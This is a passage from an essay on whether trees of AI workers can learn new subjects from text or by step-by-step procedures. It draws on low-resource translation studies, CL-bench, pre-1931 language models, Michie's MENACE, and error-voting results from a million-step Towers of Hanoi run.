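| Examples in a tidier layout, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
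| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations take up four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples barely helped. Translation into English got very slightly worse. Translation into Kalamang improved by 3.6 points, but a tidier layout of the examples achieved most of that gain without the explanations. Gemini already knew a little Guarani, and giving it the whole book lowered its score for translating English into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. With the examples alone, it scored 25.8.

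Aycock and colleagues think vocabulary explains these results. They could predict a prompt's score quite well from how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in it. The scoring method may exaggerate the effect of vocabulary, since correct words earn most of the points. Removing the examples also removes a lot of vocabulary, and even someone with good grammar can't translate a sentence without knowing the words.

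They also tested grammar more directly, by asking Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with some of the words moved. Here too, Gemini did at least as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It did best with the examples plus a standardised list of nearly 100 features of the language, such as its word order, scoring up to three percentage points higher than with the examples alone. Stated grammar can therefore help a little, at least in this form and for this task.

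This is discouraging for a tree meant to learn by writing down rules, but more encouraging for Christiano's idea of keeping every case and looking up the relevant ones. A search that found five examples for each word gave the best score in the table for translation into Kalamang, with less than 1% as much text as the book. The drawback is that a supervisor can check that every stored sentence is correct and still not know which pattern the translator used from them.

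Some evidence also supports leaving learning to ordinary training. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's examples in an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but it did worse than Gemini when translating into English.

### One rule at a time

Perhaps the models could have used the rules but didn't find the right ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Read it in Two Steps* with Zhuang, a language that has over 16 million speakers in southern China but of which their models had little prior knowledge. They collected 109 grammar rules from two textbooks, along with 608 phrases and sentences that each depend on one of those rules. They gave the model a glossary for every sentence so that missing vocabulary couldn't explain a failure.

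When the model Qwen-2.5-72B was given all 109 rules at once, it picked out the one it needed only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues then asked it, one rule at a time, whether the rule was needed to translate the sentence. It found the right rule 85% of the time when translating from Chinese into Zhuang and 89% in the other direction, along with about three others that it didn't need. A model with a tenth as many weights improved more, from 5% to 68% into Zhuang and from 3% to 55% into Chinese. This is good evidence for one claim behind the tree, that many readers who each see a small part of a text can find what a single reader of the whole text misses.

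They also rewrote the rules in the style of computer code. One rule concerns "dwg", the Zhuang word for "is". Simple positive statements leave it out, but negative ones need it, with "mbouj" (not) in front. "He is my father" is "De daxboh gou", literally "he father I", and "He is not my father" is "De mbouj dwg daxboh gou". The code version has steps to check whether the Chinese sentence contains "is not", find the subject and the rest, translate each part, and put "mbouj dwg" between them if the sentence is negative. A computer couldn't run this because nobody has written the code that finds the subject or translates it. The model has to work through the steps itself, much as a worker would.

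One of Zhang and colleagues' test sentences shows how a tree could divide the work. The Chinese sentence means "Let her speak first". The glossary gives "hawj" for "let", "de" for "her" and "gangj" for "speak", but has no entry for "first".

1. Each of 109 workers gets the sentence and one rule. One of them has the rule for doing something first, which is to put "gonq" after the action and combine it with "sien", a word for "first" borrowed from Chinese. This worker answers that the sentence needs the rule.
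2. Another worker looks up the words and writes "Hawj de gangj" (Let her speak).
3. A third applies the rule by putting "sien" before "gangj" and "gonq" after it. The result is "Hawj de sien gangj gonq", which is correct.
4. A fourth compares the result with the rule and the glossary.

In the actual experiment, one model call did the second and third steps, with no check. With only the glossary, the model wrote "Hawj de gangj" and left out "first". Given the rule in ordinary words, it wrote "Hawj de sien gonq gangj", with "gonq" before the verb. It got the sentence right when the rule was in code, or when it had two example sentences as well as the rule in words. A checker who knew no Zhuang could have caught the misplaced "gonq", since the rule puts it after the verb.

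These are the chrF++ scores over all the test sentences for the larger Qwen model, which always had the glossary:

| What else the model had | Into Zhuang | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| An irrelevant rule | 49.3 | 29.0 |
| The right rule in words | 78.7 | 50.5 |
| The right rule as code | 86.7 | 61.1 |
| Two examples of the rule | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| The right rule in words and two examples | 91.0 | 68.0 |
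| The right rule as code and two examples | 91.6 | 71.4 |

So a stated rule helps even a reader who already has examples. This is consistent with the Kalamang result, where Gemini had to search hundreds of pages of explanation by itself. The examples in this table also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues chose them to illustrate the rule that the sentence needed. When the model had to find the rules itself, the best method was to check them one at a time and use the code versions. That method scored 74.3 translating into Zhuang and 55.7 into Chinese, compared with 64.2 and 42.6 when the model was given all the rules in words.

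Zhang and colleagues kept only rules that a reader could understand without knowing other rules, which made the task easier in a way that matters for Byrnes's argument. Many rules in the Kalamang grammar refer back to earlier ones. When they gave the same model the relevant passages from that book, its scores rose by only 3.5 points for translation into Kalamang and 4.6 into English. They suggest these references as one reason, although their automatic method of extracting the passages also introduced errors. Even for Zhuang, rules that involved more steps were harder. When translating into Chinese with the rule in code, the model scored 76.3 on the easy rules and 48.6 on the hard ones.

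A tree that has no grammar book would need to write the rules itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried this by giving the model a group of examples that all depended on one rule and asking it to state the rule. Translations into Zhuang with the model's own rules scored 73.4, not far below the 78.7 for the textbook rules. Some of the model's rules were subtly wrong. "Gou yawj bonj saw neix gvaq" means "I have read this book", and "gvaq" shows that the reading is a past experience. The textbook rule is that "gvaq" follows the verb and its object. The model wrote that it usually goes at the end of the sentence, which fits both examples it saw but could fail when the sentence continues after the object. Somebody had also already sorted the examples by rule, which is a large part of a linguist's job.

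Other researchers have begun to use written rules to change the material a model works on. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, a 2025 paper on invented languages, suggests first using a set of explicit transformations to rearrange an English sentence so that it resembles the structure of the target language. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) extracts rules from a grammar book one paragraph at a time, turns them into code, and uses them to produce sentences for training a translation model. People could then inspect the rules, while the model would get its fluency from training.

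Gemini 1.5 and Qwen-2.5 both date from 2024, and newer models may learn more from a grammar book. But even a perfect score in Kalamang would be little evidence that a model could learn linear algebra from a book. A model trained on dozens of languages has already learned what nouns, prefixes and negatives are, so a new language mostly adds new words and new combinations of familiar ideas.

### Invented laws and altered mathematics

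Testing whether a model can learn a field from text requires a field that its training didn't cover. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts invent legal systems for fictional countries, design new programming languages, change definitions in science and mathematics, or use obscure material such as the manuals of new products. ("CL" stands for "context learning", and the test is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench.) The experts produced 500 texts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. A model that attempted the tasks without the texts solved fewer than 1% of them, so very few of the answers can have come from training.

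Given the texts, ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Tasks about new mathematical systems come closest to Byrnes's experiment, and most models solved fewer than 15% of those. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, where the reader mostly has to find the right provision and apply it. Models also did poorly when they had to work out an underlying law from data.

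These scores are lower than they might be because the marking is strict. Each task has about 17 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, if the chances were independent. Some requirements also have little to do with learning, such as the format of the answer, which GPT-5.1 got wrong in about 35% of its failures. But it overlooked something in the text in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in the text in 62%. Many failures included more than one of these mistakes.

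Alex argued that a model could learn from a difficult text by reasoning about it in writing. Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with low and high reasoning effort, and the extra reasoning raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 barely improved on several kinds of task and did worse on others. This is weak evidence against Alex's claim, because nobody had trained these models to write explanations for themselves in the way he proposed.

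More elaborate ways of handling the text haven't helped much either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve and found limited gains over putting the whole text in the context. It also traced where the requirements for an answer came from, and found that the task or text stated 72% of them outright. Many failures may therefore come from inattention, which a tree could reduce by having a separate worker check each requirement.

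Recursive calls come closer to a tree. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write programs that cut up a long text and call the model again on the pieces. With GPT-5, this beat summarising the text by a median of 26% across four tasks. The evidence about unfamiliar knowledge is much thinner. *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a Wizwand web page that collects results from elsewhere, lists a score of 14% for GPT-5-mini with recursive calls, and 26% with an add-on called PEEK. All the listed scores are even numbers, which suggests that the test covered only about 50 tasks. With recursive calls alone, the model met 54.5% of the individual requirements, so it was learning much more than the 14% score implies.

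CL-bench is good at keeping the answers out of training, but its texts average only about 10,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a long chain of concepts. When a text alters a definition, the rest of the field stays familiar. Dou and colleagues similarly distinguish the new knowledge from the model's own ability to reason with it. Byrnes's claim, however, is about concepts that a reader must absorb before the reasoning can start. The scores will also date quickly, because all ten models have since had much stronger successors.

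### Readers from 1913 and 1930

Another way to keep a subject out of a model is to train it only on text from before the subject existed. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford did this with talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. According to *Introducing talkie*, they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when modern programming languages did not yet exist.

The Python experiment compared models trained on old text with models of the same design trained on the web. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions and then had to write a new one, with 100 attempts at each problem. One correct attempt was enough to pass. This is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of passing.

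*Introducing talkie* reports one of the successes. A function called "encode_shift" moves every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The model had to write the function that turns "hfy" back into "cat", and it wrote the same line of code with the 5 subtracted instead of added. It learned this from context, because it had never seen Python in training. But people used ciphers long before 1931, so the model could have met the idea in its training, and "encode_shift" gave it most of the answer. It had to work out the unfamiliar notation.

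Later text can also slip past a date limit, for example in a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, and compares how well such models predict text from before and after their limits. It uses bits per byte, the amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions, so lower is better. TypewriterLM's figure rises from 1.24 before its limit to 1.60 after it, and talkie's from 1.14 to 1.61. These large gaps suggest that neither model read much later text. But an average can't rule out a small leak, and a few later pages about a subject might spoil a test of it.

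Models of this kind are also weak at reading. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the question-answering version of talkie scored 22.6 on historical knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie failed to learn physics from a textbook, that might be because no text could teach it, or because talkie isn't a very good model. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's developers were aiming for a much larger version, comparable to GPT-3, by summer 2026. That would help, but GPT-3 came out in 2020 and is weak by current standards.

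Nobody seems to have given one of these models a whole textbook of later science and tested what it learned. Some of the models needed for a fair trial exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a series called Ranke-4B, whose models are the same size but were trained on text ending at different dates from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could give the 1913 model a textbook on quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s, and ask it questions that the book doesn't answer directly. The researcher could then ask the 1946 model the same questions with and without the book. If the 1946 model did well with the book and the 1913 model didn't, the 1913 model's failure would more likely be due to missing concepts than to poor reading ability.

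Linear algebra is too old for this method. Running Byrnes's original experiment would mean removing the subject from a modern training set, along with most of physics, statistics and machine learning.

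## What step-by-step learning costs and how errors add up

If no book can teach a fresh worker a subject, the workers would have to run the learning procedure themselves, each doing one small step. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, ran such a procedure by hand in the early 1960s, when few people had access to a computer. He built a machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses, a game small enough to manage without a computer.

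### Three beads for a win

Michie called the machine MENACE, short for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. It always moves first. Each box has a drawing of one position the machine might face, and each colour of bead inside stands for a move to one of the empty squares. Rotations and reflections of a position share a box. Michie (1963) gives the number of boxes as 287 in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, but Scroggs (2015) gives 304 in *MENACE*.

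To find the machine's move, the operator picks out the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition catches one bead at the front, and its colour gives the move. At the start, the box for the opening move has four beads of each colour. The boxes for the second move have three of each, those for the third have two, and those for the fourth have one. (If there is a fifth move, only one square is left.) After the game, the operator changes each box that the machine used:

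- for a win, add three beads of the colour played;
- for a draw, add one;
- for a loss, take away the bead that was played.

In the learning step s′ = U(s, e), the bead counts are the state s, the finished game is the experience e, and these three rules are U.

Chalkdust's *Menace*, by Oliver Child, follows one short game. The machine's first bead put a nought in the middle of the top row, and the human put a cross in the centre. The second bead put a nought in the top left corner, so the human blocked the row at the top right. The human now had two crosses on a diagonal. The machine's third bead was for the middle of the left side, which didn't block the diagonal, and the human completed it. With Michie's starting numbers, the loss changes the three boxes like this:

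| Box | Beads of the colour played | All beads in the box | Chance of the same move next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 4, then 3 | 12, then 11 | 33%, then 27% |
| Second move | 3, then 2 | 12, then 11 | 25%, then 18% |
| Third move | 2, then 1 | 10, then 9 | 20%, then 11% |

This is a crude form of credit assignment. Only the third move was a mistake, because the machine could still have drawn by blocking the diagonal. Michie's rule penalises all three moves, but the third most, because later boxes start with fewer beads. He reasoned that more recent choices were more likely to be responsible for the result. Over many games the unfair penalties matter less, because a sound opening also earns beads from the wins and draws that follow it.

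According to Scroggs, Michie played 220 games against the machine in 16 hours, and after 20 games it drew consistently. Gardner (1962) adds in *How to build a game-learning machine* that Michie then tried unsound moves to try to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to deal with them, and Michie gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

The operator only has to match a board to a drawing and count beads, so a different stranger could do it at every move without knowing any strategy. MENACE is thus a small working example of what Yudkowsky expects from a tree, where the system acquires a skill that the people running it needn't have. Anyone can open a box and see that it favours the centre, but they can't tell from the beads why the centre is a good move.

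The procedure was practical because noughts and crosses has so few positions. Michie pointed out that it works only if somebody can list every position where the machine has to choose. *Building MENACEs for other games* (Scroggs, 2018) puts the number of positions in Connect 4 at about 4.5 trillion. A worker who prepared one box a minute would take more than eight million years to prepare the machine for its first game. Chess has an estimated 10⁴³ positions.

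### The price of arithmetic

The cost of learning in this way is roughly

cost = n × c × r × w,

where n is the number of steps the learner takes, c is the number of calls to workers in each step, r is the number of times the tree repeats each call for reliability, and w is the price of one call in time or money.

For MENACE, n is 220 games. Each game needs up to four draws from a box and up to four changes to the beads, so c is about eight. Michie didn't repeat anything, so r is 1. That makes at most 1,760 small jobs in 16 hours, or a little over half a minute each, including the time he spent on his own moves.

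A neural network doesn't need a box for every position, because its weights can capture patterns that many positions share. But every example may change every weight. The usual estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) per token of training text. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go towards the prediction, and the other four go towards working out the corrections. A network with a million parameters, trained on ten million tokens, therefore needs

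6 × 10⁶ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹³ operations.

At one worker-minute per step, this is about 114 million years of continuous work, or a trillion hours. If everyone alive joined in, each person would work for about 125 hours. A modern graphics processor can do the same amount of arithmetic in about a second. Saving and reusing answers, as Ought suggests, wouldn't help much, because the numbers are different nearly every time and looking up an answer is also a step.

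This network is tiny compared with talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of old English-language text. By the same estimate, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations. At one minute each, those operations would take about three million times the age of the universe.

A tree of workers therefore has time only for large steps, in which each worker uses judgement to do the equivalent of many small calculations. A million worker-minutes is more than eight years of full-time work, but the million-parameter network needs six million operations for its first token. The same million minutes would be enough for about 4,400 edits to the German dictionary, if writing and testing each edit took 15 workers 15 minutes each. Xiao and colleagues had language models fit a straight line by rewriting a description of it, which took 220 calls in total.

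In the one-weight example, any step size below 0.25 brings w closer to 5, the right answer, every time, and the worker needn't know what w is for. In a network with many weights, a small enough step against the gradient still reduces the error on the examples that produced it, though this doesn't guarantee that the network will do well on other examples. Rewriting a rule in words is a larger step and has no similar guarantee. The rule about doors and keys fixed three of the ten test sentences for "Schloss" but broke another, and nobody could have known that without testing it. Each test adds to c, and it can't catch mistakes on kinds of sentence that the testers left out.

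Michie found that even a mechanical procedure goes wrong if its steps are too large. His computer version of MENACE, which played about a game a second, never became infallible when it learned against an opponent who moved at random. He thought this was almost certainly because the rewards and penalties were too strong, so early results skewed the program's play in ways that later games never fully corrected. Child had a similar problem with his copy of MENACE. A random opponent often failed to block an obvious threat, so the machine won with bad moves, and the beads added as a reward made it more likely to repeat them.

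### Twenty times slower, or a million

In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano both said how much slowdown they would accept. Yudkowsky wanted a factor closer to 20 than to a million. He was discussing a way to get trustworthy imitations of people from untrusted AI systems by training a million predictors and comparing them, but his reason applies to any slow method. A project that needs a million times as much computing power as its rivals won't stay ahead of them. Christiano agreed that a factor of a million was unacceptable, and thought that even a factor of ten left almost no hope.

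Training a neural network by hand is nowhere near either limit, even if models replace the people. A model with a billion weights uses about two billion operations to write one token. If it writes ten tokens to report the result of one multiplication, it uses 20 billion operations to do the work of one, which is a 20-billion-fold slowdown before any checking.

The same person rejects a tenfold slowdown and told Dai and Saunders that the tree's computing time should be enormous. These positions are compatible because nobody runs the full tree, since distillation is supposed to reach the tree's answers without visiting every worker.

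Suppose every worker has 100 assistants and the tree has five levels of assistants. Answering one question with the full tree takes about ten billion calls. With distillation, each training example takes one call for the worker and 100 to the model from the previous round. Five rounds with a million examples each would take 505 million calls, about a twentieth of what the full tree uses on one question. Training the model also takes compute, but after that each question takes one call. Adding a sixth level would make the full tree 100 times larger but add only one more round of training. Christiano worries about how much slower the whole distillation process is than training a model directly on the task.

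Distillation works if the model can find a shortcut to the answers of a large group of workers. For many questions it probably can, just as a practised person can estimate a product without writing out the multiplication. A shortcut is less likely when the workers are carrying out gradient descent. If Byrnes is right that there is no practical substitute for running the updates, distillation can't remove most of the computation in learning by arithmetic. It could still help with learning by large steps, where a model might learn to write in one call the dictionary entry that used to take 32 workers.

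### One mistake in a thousand

A learner that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. Suppose each worker gets its step right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 steps, just under half for 693, and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

A tree can reduce these errors by having several workers do each step and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep asking workers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If k = 2 and all mistaken workers give the same wrong answer, the first two workers are both right with probability 0.998001 and both wrong with probability 0.000001. Otherwise they disagree, the vote is tied, and it in effect starts over. The wrong answer therefore wins about one time in a million.

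In general, if p is the chance that a single worker is right, the vote gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the chance of getting all s steps right is that number to the power s. With p = 0.999, the results are:

| Steps | No voting | Ahead by two | Ahead by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% | over 99.99% |
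| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 36.7% | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes just over three votes per step on average. A task that would almost certainly fail with one vote per step therefore becomes nearly certain to succeed with only about three times the work. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about a thousand times less likely, so a billion steps would need a lead of only four.

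Less accurate workers need more votes per step. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, workers who are right 90% of the time must vote until one answer leads by eight votes, which takes about ten votes per step. Workers who are right 60% of the time need a lead of 40, which takes about 200 votes per step.

The number of steps given to each worker matters even more. Suppose workers are 99% accurate on a single step, and each does 1,000 steps before anyone compares answers. About one worker in 23,000 will get every step right, so collecting three correct answers would take about 70,000 workers. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per worker, so they recommend dividing the task as finely as possible.

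This is a problem for a tree that learns, because a few large steps that require judgement are cheaper, but voting works best on a great many small steps that require almost no judgement.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

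Earlier in 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues had given the puzzle to leading reasoning models and asked for the full list of moves. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in the same year that models failed at long tasks even when given a correct plan. They also found that small gains in accuracy per step let models complete much longer tasks. Raising it from 99% to 99.9%, for example, increases the number of steps a model can complete half the time from 68 to 692. Later models have probably raised these limits considerably.

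In MAKER, Meyerson and colleagues' system, each model call makes one move. The call receives a general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new positions, which go to the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small one that doesn't reason at length before answering. The required lead was three votes.

The system also threw away any reply that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. Long replies usually meant that the model had become confused. Its error rate was around one in a thousand on shorter replies, but around one in ten once a reply passed 700 tokens. At first, a program repaired badly formatted replies instead, which turned out to be a mistake. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. With repaired replies,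 this happened much more often, so the formatting errors were a sign that something else had gone wrong.

MAKER solved the puzzle without a single error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, though one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. If v is the share of replies that the system keeps, the expected cost is about

s × k × w / (v(2p − 1)),

so the number of repetitions r in the earlier cost formula is k / (v(2p − 1)), or slightly over three. That comes to more than 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. They add that reasoning models with still higher prices would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they never made a mistake, because of the price of a million calls.

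MAKER's result answers one of the practical objections to Turing's argument, that the workers would have to be free of error. But a million steps is very few for a learner that works by arithmetic. Training the million-parameter network with workers who are 99.9% accurate would need a lead of five votes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ calls, nearly 100 million times as many as MAKER used.

There is less evidence from 2026 about long chains of steps like these. The Strands Agents run on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which used a new agent for every call, is fairly similar. But those agents could write programs to do long calculations, and a wrong move in such games often adds only a few extra actions.

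### When nobody knows the next step

Meyerson and colleagues gave the workers in the Hanoi experiment a strategy that determined each move, to test whether models can carry out a plan separately from whether they can think of one. They assume that the steps are small enough for a worker to have a good chance of finding the right answer, and that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. They leave open whether all important problems can be divided into such steps, and whether anyone could find the division.

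A known procedure also helps with voting. Two correct workers in the Hanoi puzzle write the same move, so a program can count their votes, but two good linguists revising a dictionary entry will probably write different sentences, and another worker has to decide whether they mean the same thing. The researchers could also measure p before they started because they knew the correct answer to every move, whereas a tree learning a new language has no list of correct answers.

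In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the models choose the steps as well. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces and combined the results. The setup is close to Ought's tree, and they tried it on the same kind of problem, multiplying large numbers. They call the results promising, but the models had already learned in training how to break up a multiplication.

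A single wrong move ruins a Hanoi solution, but many learning procedures can recover from mistakes. If Michie had occasionally added a bead to the wrong box, later games would have corrected the error. A slightly wrong gradient usually does little harm, because the next step starts from wherever the last one ended. A tree might therefore need fewer votes on steps like these. It would need more care with grammar rules, since other workers may write further rules that depend on a mistaken one before anyone notices.

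When most workers share a mistake, as they might in Dai's example of implicature, voting makes a correct result less likely. If 40% of workers give the right answer and the rest all give the same wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%.
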